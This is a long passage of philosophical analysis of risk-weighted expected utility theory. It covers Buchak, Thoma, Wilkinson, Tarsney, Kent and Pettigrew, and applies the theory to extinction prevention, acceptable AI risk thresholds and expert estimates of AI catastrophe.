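Under REU, the parts of an option have no fixed value, so an agent must describe the possible outcomes in full before weighing them. Suppose a policy offers an even chance of flourishing, with a utility of 100, or extinction, with a utility of 0. With r(p) = p², the policy is worth 25. If flourishing is instead equally likely to have a utility of 50 or 150, the policy is worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.0625 × 100 = 18.75. An expected utility maximiser values the policy at 50 in both cases, and so can use the average utility of flourishing.

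Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg used this feature to challenge Buchak's treatment of the Allais paradox. A million dollars is a gamble over the lives it might lead to, so they modelled each of the three prizes as a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2. If the curves have a spread of 0.2 or more, no exponent k produces the usual Allais choices. At a spread of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 do, but a person would then have to be almost perfectly certain that the million would make their life better.

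Buchak responds that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars makes very bad lives much less likely. She says this restores the usual answers under more plausible assumptions. She also thinks people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

The same difficulty arises for the three AI futures. Buchak shows that an agent can treat a group of outcomes as one unit if nothing outside the group ranks between its best and worst members and the overall chance of each group stays fixed. Lasting tyranny doesn't meet the first condition for anyone who ranks a comfortable tyranny above extinction and a miserable one below it. They need to enter the two tyrannies into the calculation separately, because using a single average value could lead them to choose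 the wrong policy.

### Choice over time

Buchak follows the philosopher R. A. Briggs in calling her example REU maximiser Rhoda. If r(p) = p² and the three prizes have the same utilities as before (0, 1 and 2), Rhoda values the certain million at 1 and the Allais gamble at 0.9901.

Now suppose she can choose after an official announces whether the winning ticket is one of the first 11. If it is not, both options pay $1 million. If it is, the gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million, so she will take it, because it is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, compared with 1 for the million. She still values money as she did before, and she knew all along that this announcement might come.

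Rhoda can see in advance that waiting will leave her with the gamble she ranked lower. She would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to remove the later choice, or about $9,900 if her utility rises evenly over the first million. If she pays $5,000, she ends up with $995,000 for certain, when she could have had the full $1 million for certain by waiting and then refusing the gamble. Expected utility maximisers never face this problem. Learning that one of the first 11 tickets has won scales up the probabilities of those tickets equally, so the option they preferred at the start is still at least as good.

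There are three ways of handling such a sequence:

- A naive chooser does whatever looks best at each moment, and so drifts into the gamble.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them, and so pays to remove the option.
- A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. She keeps the million even though she would now prefer the gamble.

Buchak agrees that a naive Rhoda is irrational, but thinks she can defend herself by being resolute or sophisticated. A resolute Rhoda loses nothing, but she has the difficulty of explaining why she should follow an old plan when, by her own standards, she has good reason to abandon it.

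The sophisticated Rhoda does lose something, and Briggs objects that the better plan was available to her, since she could have carried out every step of it. Buchak answers that people who favour sophisticated choice usually see a person over time as a series of separate selves, none of whom can choose for the others. The earlier Rhoda cannot make the later one keep the million, just as one player in a game cannot make another cooperate. Two players who each do the best they can may still reach a result that both think is worse than another possible result, and the usual view is that neither is irrational.

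Buchak concedes that her theory is incompatible with holding both that people should choose in the sophisticated way and that it is irrational to follow a series of choices that is worse than another available series. Anyone who finds both views convincing should reject REU. I think the resolute reply is stronger for individuals, who do carry out plans, than for governments, because a minister who plans to refuse a gamble may have left office by the time it is offered.

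### When free information is unwelcome

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing, but an REU maximiser sometimes does. Briggs strengthens the case by adding a small payment for accepting the information. A sophisticated Rhoda would turn down both the announcement and, say, $5,000, because accepting them would lead her to take the gamble.

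The same numbers fit a decision about AI. Suppose a government must decide whether to license a system. Refusing always has a utility of 1. If the government licenses the system, there is an 89% chance that it is too weak to matter (utility 1), a 10% chance that it brings great benefits (utility 2), and a 1% chance that it causes a disaster (utility 0). A government with r(p) = p² would refuse, since licensing is worth 0.9901. Now suppose a free test could show whether the system is powerful, but not whether it is safe. If it showed that the system was powerful, the government would want to license it. A sophisticated government would foresee this and prefer not to run the test.

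It seems perverse to avoid evidence about a dangerous technology out of caution. A resolute government could run the test safely, but would have to ignore the result. The problem arises when evidence makes a gamble more tempting without removing its worst case. A test that revealed whether the system would cause a disaster would remove the worst case, because the government could license the system only if it was beneficial. This would guarantee a utility of 1 and give a 10% chance of 2, for an REU of 1.01, so the government would welcome that test.

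### The long run

Resolute choice protects REU from the charge of inconsistency but exposes it to another objection. A resolute person evaluates a plan for a whole series of decisions, and good and bad luck tend to even out over a long series, so even a risk-averse person may choose much as an expected utility maximiser does.

Sheila, the birdwatcher, is a good example. Suppose she will make the same kind of trip n times, that every trip is independent of the others, and that she cares about the total number of new species. Shapwick Heath gives her 49n. Leighton Moss gives her 50n on average, with a standard deviation of 50√n. If r(p) = p², its REU is the average of the worse of two draws, which for a bell curve is about 0.564 standard deviations below the mean. The total is therefore worth about

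50n − 28.2√n.

The penalty for risk grows with the square root of the number of trips, while the advantage of one extra species per trip grows in proportion to the number of trips. Leighton Moss is therefore the better choice for more than about 800 trips.

| Number of trips | Leighton Moss, REU per trip | Shapwick Heath, REU per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 49 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 49 |
| 100 | 47.2 | 49 |
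| 1,000 | 49.1 | 49 |

In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) concludes that REU is not a real alternative to expected utility theory. If rational people are guided by their attitudes to long courses of action, REU recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility. If they may instead consider decisions one at a time, or group them however they like, their choices depend on the grouping, and REU no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

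In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves part of what this objection requires. For any continuous risk function, if one option has a higher expected value than another, it will also have the higher REU when both are repeated independently enough times. The result also holds when the decisions are not identical. If Sheila already expects to take about 200 gambles like Leighton Moss, one more is worth taking because it adds so little to the spread of her total.

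But Wilkinson finds large exceptions. Two options with the same expected value never become equally attractive to a risk-avoidant agent, however often they repeat. More risk-averse people need more repetitions before REU and expected utility agree. For any finite number of other gambles, some stakes are also high enough to make the two theories disagree. If the stakes of Sheila's single decision were a thousand times larger, she would need about 200 million ordinary gambles in the background, instead of 200, before the risky option ranked higher under REU. Wilkinson's examples of rare, weighty decisions include Truman's use of the atomic bomb and Norman Borlaug's choice to develop new kinds of wheat. Without resolute choice, decisions near the end of a person's life are another exception, because few gambles remain.

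Even in ordinary cases, convergence can be slower than Wilkinson suggests. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101, and states that someone with r(p) = p² would prefer the risky option after 11 repetitions. The correct number is about 320,000. After 11 repetitions there is still a 90% chance of having cured nobody, and the REU of the risky series is about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe one. At $50 per donation, 320,000 repetitions would cost $16 million, more than most people will ever give away. The correction supports Wilkinson's own conclusion that risk aversion still makes a difference in the long run.

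### Large background uncertainty

A person may be unsure how well things will go for reasons unconnected to the decision at hand. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proves that under certain conditions, enough of this background uncertainty can make an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominant over a safer one that it would not dominate otherwise. Every REU maximiser with a strictly increasing risk function must then prefer the option with the higher expected value, no matter how risk-averse they are.

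For example, an even chance of 100 units of value or nothing does not dominate 49 units for certain, because the gamble is less likely to reach a total of 49. If both options also include an independent and very uncertain amount of background value, the total could fall short of a given level because of either the gamble or the background. As the background becomes more uncertain, losing the gamble matters less to the chance of reaching that level. Eventually, the gamble's slightly higher average makes it more likely than the certain option to reach any given level.

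The shape of the background matters as well as its size. In a double-exponential curve, the probability falls by a constant proportion with each step away from the middle. If the background follows this curve, the gamble becomes dominant once the background's standard deviation passes about 1,770 units, or 18 times the amount at stake. If the background follows a bell curve, extreme results are much rarer and the gamble never becomes dominant, however wide the curve is. Someone with k = 2 would still prefer the gamble once the standard deviation passed about 705 units, but a sufficiently risk-averse person would not.

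### Extinction cannot be repeated

The averaging in Sheila's case depends on gains from some trips making up for losses on others, but no later success can make up for extinction. A government may make many decisions that each carry a small risk of extinction, but they all put the same future at stake.

Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The probability that humanity survives them all is about 90.5%. With r(p) = p², survival has a weight of 81.9% and extinction 18.1%, nearly twice its probability of 9.5%. For a single decision, the weight is also about twice the probability. Repetition has therefore barely reduced the effect of risk aversion, whereas for Sheila it would have made the effect negligible.

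Ordinary background uncertainty does not help much either. Wilkinson's and Tarsney's results require a background that is the same whichever way the gamble turns out. Most uncertainty about human history does not meet this requirement. Much of what we do not know about the value of the future concerns what people will do and how well they will live, and that uncertainty disappears if humanity dies out.

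Uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe could be of the right kind. The forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains Tarsney's result in terms of extreme uncertainty about how much moral value the universe contains. If vast numbers of other beings may exist, with lives that go well or badly, the human future might be a small part of a very uncertain total. A risk-averse person who cares about that total could then have to choose as an expected utility maximiser would, even in decisions about extinction.

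This conclusion assumes that value elsewhere in the universe counts in the decision, is independent of what happens on Earth, and is uncertain enough compared with everything at stake in the human future. Someone who applies REU only to the human future avoids the result, but needs to explain why the rest of the universe should be left out. The argument from background uncertainty may therefore apply to extinction, even though the argument from repetition does not.

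### When there is no average to maximise

Risk-averse theories may also have an advantage over expected value theory, which ranks options by their average moral value. Some gambles have no average at all. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the value of the outcome is 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

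1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum approaches about 0.69 in this order, but rearranging the terms can produce any total. No order is the correct one, so the game has no expected value, and expected value theory cannot rank it even as equal to itself.

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. It is undefined if there is any chance, however small, that someone will one day play the Pasadena game for moral stakes. Because we might claim to know that no one ever will, Wilkinson relies more on a model in which future civilisation consists of separate clusters that reproduce, and argues that the total value of such a future could also have no expected value. Anyone who maximises the expected total value of all lives would then be unable to say that any option is better than any other. A risk-sensitive theory might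 reduce the influence of these extreme possibilities and make options comparable again, which Wilkinson presented as a surprising argument for risk aversion in moral decisions.

However, the argument does not support giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. With r(p) = p², the gains in the Pasadena game shrink to a finite sum, but the weights on its extreme losses are about double their probabilities, so the game is worth minus infinity. Any future with equally extreme losses would also be worth minus infinity, so all such options would tie. To get a finite value, a risk function has to give both the most extreme losses and the most extreme gains less weight than their probabilities. Wilkinson therefore asks for the right mixture of risk aversion and risk seeking. Such a function would underweight the very unlikely, very bad futures that a cautious person might worry about most.

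It may also be possible to compare these options without any sensitivity to risk. In the published version of *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) discusses the argument for risk sensitivity but does not endorse it. He proposes a stronger extension of expected value theory that can rank the problematic futures while staying neutral about risk.

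## The argument that risk aversion strengthens the priority on preventing extinction

If a rational person may give bad outcomes extra weight, a short argument suggests that such a person should care more than others about preventing human extinction:

1. Extinction is the worst outcome that could happen.
2. A risk-avoidant person gives the worst outcome a weight greater than its probability.
3. Reducing the chance of extinction is therefore worth more to a risk-avoidant person than its expected utility.

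The first premise is a judgement about value, and anyone who ranks some lasting tyranny below extinction will reject it. The second follows from the definition of risk avoidance. But the two premises do not guarantee the conclusion, because the value of a small cut in the risk depends on how much it changes the weight on extinction, and even a large weight can change very little.

### Insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets

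Buchak compares three kinds of programme that a donor might fund:

- Existential insurance lowers the probability of a very bad event. Her examples are campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons and preparing for pandemics.
- A steady increase programme brings a small, reliable benefit, such as nets that protect people from malaria.
- An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of a very good event that is otherwise unlikely, such as the settlement of Mars.

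She gives the bad event a utility of −100, the good event 100, and the ordinary course of things 0. Each programme adds one unit of expected utility. The insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the ordinary course, and the lottery ticket moves one point from the ordinary course to the good event. The steady programme adds a little over one unit of utility if neither event happens. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the three.

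Suppose that the bad and good events each have a 5% chance. With r(p) = p², the world without any of the programmes is worth

−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 = −9.5.

The insurance raises 0.95² to 0.96², for a gain of 1.91. The lottery ticket raises 0.05² to 0.06², for a gain of only 0.11. The steady programme adds 1.11 units to an outcome with a weight of 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.90, for a gain of 1.00. Other exponents give these gains:

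| Programme | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Steady increase | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Each gain is the average slope of the risk function over a range of probabilities: 0.95 to 0.96 for the insurance, 0.05 to 0.95 for the steady programme, and 0.05 to 0.06 for the lottery ticket. A convex function gets steeper as the probability rises, so every risk-avoidant donor ranks the programmes in the same order, however likely the two events are.

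In this comparison, a risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance and a risk-inclined donor prefers the lottery ticket, so neither chooses the programme that is sure to help, though it might seem the cautious choice. A donor who dislikes relying on unknown probabilities may still have a reason to choose that programme. Buchak also notes that real programmes rarely have the same average value. When their averages differ, her result shows only how risk aversion shifts the comparison.

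AI policies often change the chances of both extremes. Suppose that faster development moves one percentage point of probability from the ordinary course to the good event and another to the bad event. Expected utility stays the same, but someone with k = 2 counts this as a loss of 1.78 units. To offset one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk, the probability of the good event would have to rise by 9.6 percentage points. If the good event already had a 50% chance, a rise of 1.9 percentage points would be enough.

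### How much more prevention is worth

Let p be the probability of the worst outcome, and let D be the difference in utility between it and the next-worst. If a policy moves a small probability e from the worst outcome to the next-worst, expected utility rises by e × D. Risk-weighted expected utility rises by

[r(1 − p + e) − r(1 − p)] × D ≈ r′(1 − p) × e × D,

where r′ is the slope of the risk function. Prevention is therefore worth r′(1 − p) times its expected-utility value. With r(p) = pᵏ, this multiplier is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For a risk-avoidant person it is close to k when the worst outcome is unlikely, and it is never more than k.

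| Probability of the worst outcome | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.94 | 9.14 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 2.71 | 6.30 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.43 | 3.87 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

For k = 2, the multiplier falls below 1 once the probability of the worst outcome exceeds 50%, and risk aversion then weakens the priority on prevention. This threshold is lower for more risk-averse people, at about 42% for k = 3 and 23% for k = 10.

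Slightly reducing the probability of a likely catastrophe is worth less under risk aversion because the catastrophe already has most of the weight. If extinction has a probability of 60%, its weight for k = 2 is 84%, and cutting the probability to 59% lowers the weight by only 0.8 points, whereas cutting it from 1% to zero lowers the weight by 2 points. Removing the whole 60% risk would still be worth 1.4 times its value under expected utility, so only partial reductions can lose value.

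Above the crossing point, risk aversion lowers the priority of prevention relative to some benefits but still raises it relative to others. The multiplier gives the value of prevention relative to a benefit that people receive whatever happens later, such as medical treatment this year. Risk aversion also reduces the value of benefits that arrive only if humanity survives, such as a sea wall that will be useful in 2080, multiplying it by (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Relative to the sea wall, prevention is therefore worth exactly k times as much as an expected utility maximiser would think, however likely extinction is. A minister with k = 2 who puts extinction at 60% has reason to move some money from prevention to current patients, and some from sea walls to prevention.

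The case for prevention may not depend on risk aversion. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, even if future generations do not matter. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. It gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. At this level of risk, a government with k = 2 would pay nearly twice as much as a risk-neutral one for each small reduction. Risk aversion would therefore justify funding more measures, but many would be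 worth funding without it.

### When survival is also a gamble

The multiplier r′(1 − p) applies when avoiding the worst outcome leads to the next-worst one. But survival could lead to many futures, and a risk-avoidant person also discounts the best of them.

Set the utility of extinction at zero. Let E be the expected utility of the future if humanity survives, and R its risk-weighted expected utility. With r(p) = pᵏ, the whole prospect is worth (1 − p)ᵏ × R, so a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth

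k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × R/E

times its expected-utility value. For a risk-avoidant person R is smaller than E, unless every surviving future is equally good.

Suppose that survival has a 10% chance of leading to a magnificent future worth 1,000, and otherwise leads to a mediocre one worth 10. The expected value of survival, E, is then 109, of which 100 comes from the magnificent future. For k = 2, its risk-weighted value, R, is 10 + 0.1² × 990 = 19.9. If the risk of extinction is 5%, preventing it is worth 0.36 times its expected-utility value. Risk aversion therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction by almost two thirds, even though extinction is the worst outcome and its weight is nearly twice its probability. If the magnificent future has a 90% chance instead, preventing extinction is worth 1.8 times its expected-utility value.

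Risk aversion is hard to add to the usual longtermist argument, because that argument often relies on a modest chance of an enormous future, the kind of prospect a risk-avoidant person values least. The combination works better for people who expect a surviving civilisation to do well, or who care mainly about the people alive today. It works badly for someone who agrees with Pettigrew that middling futures are by far the most likely but thinks most of the expected value comes from other futures.

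### The highest acceptable risk

The same formula can set a limit on how much danger to accept. Suppose a government can keep a safe status quo, with a utility of 0, or allow a powerful AI system. The system causes a catastrophe with probability p, for a loss of L, and otherwise brings a gain of G. Allowing it has a risk-weighted expected utility of

−L + (1 − p)ᵏ × (L + G).

This is at least zero as long as

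p ≤ 1 − [L/(L + G)]^(1/k).

| Size of the loss | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 0.50% | 0.33% |

When the loss is much larger than the gain, the limit is roughly the expected utility maximiser's limit divided by k. A government that would accept a risk of up to 10% under expected utility theory should accept at most 5.1% if k = 2. A change in values can have a larger effect. Someone who thinks the loss is 99 times the gain, rather than 9 times, accepts about a tenth of the risk at every exponent in the table.

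The status quo may not be safe. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from other causes, which AI would remove while bringing a risk of its own. If the loss is nine times the gain, the highest acceptable risk from AI rises from 10% to 14.5% for k = 1, from 5.1% to 9.9% for k = 2, and from 3.5% to 8.3% for k = 3. A minister with k = 2 who believes this will accept about as much risk from AI as an expected utility maximiser who thinks the status quo is safe. If AI instead leaves the other dangers as they are and adds an independent one, the original limits still apply to the risk it adds.

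### Kent and the particle collider

Another way to set a limit is to start from risks that society already refuses to take. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003, first circulated in 2000) does this for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people had worried that its collisions might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group also used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe and stringent.

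Kent multiplied the bound by the world population, then about six billion, to get 120 expected deaths. He thought the collider would clearly not have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below about ten.

Kent argues that a tiny chance of killing everyone can be compared to certain deaths, and is at least as bad as the expected number of them, on two assumptions. The first is risk aversion, meaning that a gamble is worth no more than the average value of its outcomes. The second is that losing many lives at once is at least as bad as the same number of single deaths added together. The risk may be much worse than the expected number of deaths suggests. REU quantifies the effect of the first assumption. If every death counts equally, the collider's bound is as bad as 240 certain deaths for someone with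 k = 2, and 360 for someone with k = 3.

Kent also compared the bound with British policy on radioactive waste, which set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, each living a century, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

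Almost all of this tightening comes from counting future people, which makes the limit ten million times stricter. A risk exponent of 2 would only halve the limit, and the exponent would have to be about ten million for risk aversion alone to match the effect of future lives. Kent is right that expected deaths can understate how bad a catastrophe would be, but the size of the understatement depends far more on whether future people count than on any ordinary aversion to risk.

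The most important objection is that these limits leave out the benefits of taking the risk. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and that the collider would not have been allowed to kill 120 people despite its benefits. The objection is stronger for AI because the possible benefits are much larger. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which only an immense benefit could justify. The 5.1% limit for k = 2 assumes such a benefit, since a gain one ninth the size of the loss is comparable to saving almost 900 million lives. If the gain were comparable to saving eight million lives, the limit would be 0.1% for k = 1 and 0.05% for k = 2.

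Some people involved in collider policy preferred a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which permits an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent estimates that natural risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year, and uses one in a billion as the test's limit. He objects that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. AI would probably fail this test as well, because a 1% risk spread over a century is about one in 10,000 per year, or 100,000 times the limit.

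### How likely experts think extinction is

Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey published in 2025. They estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, at least 95% of the people who answered any question also answered the extinction questions they were shown, so it is unlikely that only the most worried respondents chose to answer.

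*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a more recent panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The chance of extinction should be lower, since a catastrophe on this scale need not end in extinction.

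Individual estimates are even further apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026, CBS News reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*), which Tom's Hardware describes as the chance over the next ten years (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

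These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. "Catastrophe" can be defined even more loosely. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those outcomes include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). Such figures should not be used in a calculation about extinction.

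### Whether probabilities or attitudes divide people more

We can compare the two kinds of disagreement by asking how risk-averse someone with a given estimate of the risk must be to refuse the AI gamble. If the loss is nine times the gain and the status quo is safe, they should refuse once k exceeds ln(0.9)/ln(1 − p).

| Probability of catastrophe | Refuse if k is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 |
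| 2% (median expert, slow progress) | 5.2 |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 2.05 |
| 10% (median expert, rapid progress) | 1.0 |
| 16.2% (mean of AI researchers) | 0.60 |
| 70% (top of the researchers' middle 90%) | 0.09 |

Exponents between 1 and 3 cover a wide range of attitudes. Someone with k = 3 values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at only 12.5 units. With k = 10.5 they would value it at less than 0.1 units, which is hard to believe of anyone. Attitudes to risk are therefore unlikely to change the answer of a person who puts the risk at 1% or one who puts it at 70%. The first will almost certainly accept the gamble, and the second will refuse unless they give the good outcome enormous extra weight.

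Attitudes to risk affect the decision for people who put the probability of catastrophe at around 3.5% to 10%. The median AI researcher is in this range, and should accept the gamble if k = 1, narrowly accept it if k = 2, and refuse it if k = 3. But going from k = 1 to k = 3 only divides the highest acceptable probability by about three, while the median expert's estimate is five times higher for rapid progress than for slow. Estimates vary much more than that across all the researchers. People's probability estimates therefore seem to divide them more than their attitudes to risk do, at least when they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

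Stated probabilities may already include some caution, which weakens the comparison. A researcher who answers 20% may believe the risk is 10% and think it wiser to err on the high side. Applying a risk exponent of 2 to that answer would count the same caution twice. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", so the figures may partly reflect temperament.

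Attitudes to risk would matter more if people agreed about the probabilities. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models' estimates probably reflect published surveys and other human writing, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the risk. But people whose estimates were this close would be choosing near the limit, where exponents between about 0.6 and 3 are enough to change the decision.

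## The objection that a long miserable future is worse than extinction

The case for giving extinction extra priority assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew's model includes a worse one, a billion years of near-universal misery. In this model, a moderately risk-averse person who wants the world to go well should prefer a slightly higher chance of extinction to a slightly lower one. Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. In the version *The Monist* published in 2024, he concedes that the conclusion seems wrong to him but says he cannot find the faulty step.

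### The argument for longtermism

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend the stronger claim that in many situations, the most important feature of what we do is its effect on the long-term future.

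Their argument depends on how many people may live in the future. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, and that ten billion people would live in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion. An asteroid defence system costing $20 billion might halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 each.

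Risk aversion makes the defence system less cost-effective. For someone with the risk function r(p) = p¹·⁵, the 0.1% chance of a billion-year future has a weight of only about 0.003%, so the system is worth about 2.4 million lives, at a cost of roughly $8,400 per life. But it still does some good. Preventing extinction can lower risk-weighted expected utility (REU) only if survival might lead to something worse than extinction.

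### Four futures and two imaginary charities

The idea that some futures would be worse than extinction dates back to at least 1931, when Winston Churchill imagined a future so wretched that the destruction of the Earth by a wandering star "might be a merciful deliverance" (quoted in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*).

Pettigrew defines one unit of utility as a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the best future, ten billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁹ units. In the worst future, just as many people live for just as long in pain that is as bad as the pleasure is good. The middling future covers everything from a short happy future to a long mediocre one.

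| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight for k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew grants that the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, because many longtermists expect the great rise in average well-being over the past thousand years to continue.

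A wealthy donor has three options: keep the money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to what they had before. (Pettigrew's text has "one in ten thousand" beside the numeral 1/10⁵, in the published version as well as the 2022 draft. Only 1 in 100,000 fits the results he reports.)

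Under expected utility theory, a gift to the Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, and a gift to the Foundation lowers it by about a billion. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of life. The Fund therefore ranks first by a wide margin, followed by doing nothing and then the Foundation.

With k = 1.5, the order reverses. The Fund lowers REU by about 9 million units, and the Foundation raises it by about the same amount. An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme, since someone with it still values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units.

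The argument also assumes that REU applies to moral choices as well as personal ones. Pettigrew argues that it does, because a theory of value ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose when we are unsure which outcome will follow. In the published version, Sheila is a donor instead of a birdwatcher. She can ensure that 49 extra people live happy lives after her death, or take an even chance of 100 or none. Choosing the 49 still seems rational, and she can't be doing it to avoid regret, because she will die before the result is known. Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to donors who are not risk-averse themselves, arguing that their choice affects other people who are.

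### Why the order reverses

Under expected utility theory, the happy future has 100 times the weight of the miserable one. An exponent of 1.5 divides the weight of the happy future by about 316 and multiplies the weight of the miserable future by 1.5. The miserable future then has almost five times the weight of the happy one.

We can find the exponent at which the order changes by looking at what a donation does to these weights. Let p be the probability of the happy future and m the probability of the miserable one. If a donation makes survival more likely by a small proportion d, both probabilities rise by that proportion. The weight of the happy future, pᵏ, rises by about k × d × pᵏ, and the weight of the miserable future, roughly k × m, rises by about k × d × m. The two futures are equally far from extinction in utility, so the harm exceeds the benefit once

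pᵏ < m.

With Pettigrew's figures, pᵏ equals m when k = 1.4. Making extinction less likely also makes the middling future more likely, and counting that future's small value raises the crossing point to 1.41. A person with this exponent would accept 38 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing.

### How much depends on the assumed probabilities

The condition pᵏ < m depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ratio. REU discounts a best outcome more heavily the less likely it is. Someone can therefore agree with Pettigrew that happiness is 100 times as likely as misery and still need far more risk aversion to reach his conclusion. The table keeps his utilities and his 1% chance of extinction.

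| Probability of the happy future | Probability of the miserable future | Hastening extinction ranks higher if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1.20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew) | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.94 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | about 230 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 7.7 |

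Someone who gives the happy future a 50% chance would need an exponent of 7.7. With that exponent, they would value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at less than half a unit. Few people are that cautious, so the possibility of a miserable future does not give someone this hopeful a good reason to stop trying to prevent extinction, even though misery is now 50,000 times as likely as in Pettigrew's model.

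The answer also changes sharply when misery becomes less likely. Saving the middling future is worth about 10¹¹ units, the same as avoiding a 1 in 100 million chance of the miserable future. If misery is much less likely than that, the value of the middling future outweighs the risk of misery, and no ordinary degree of risk aversion favours extinction.

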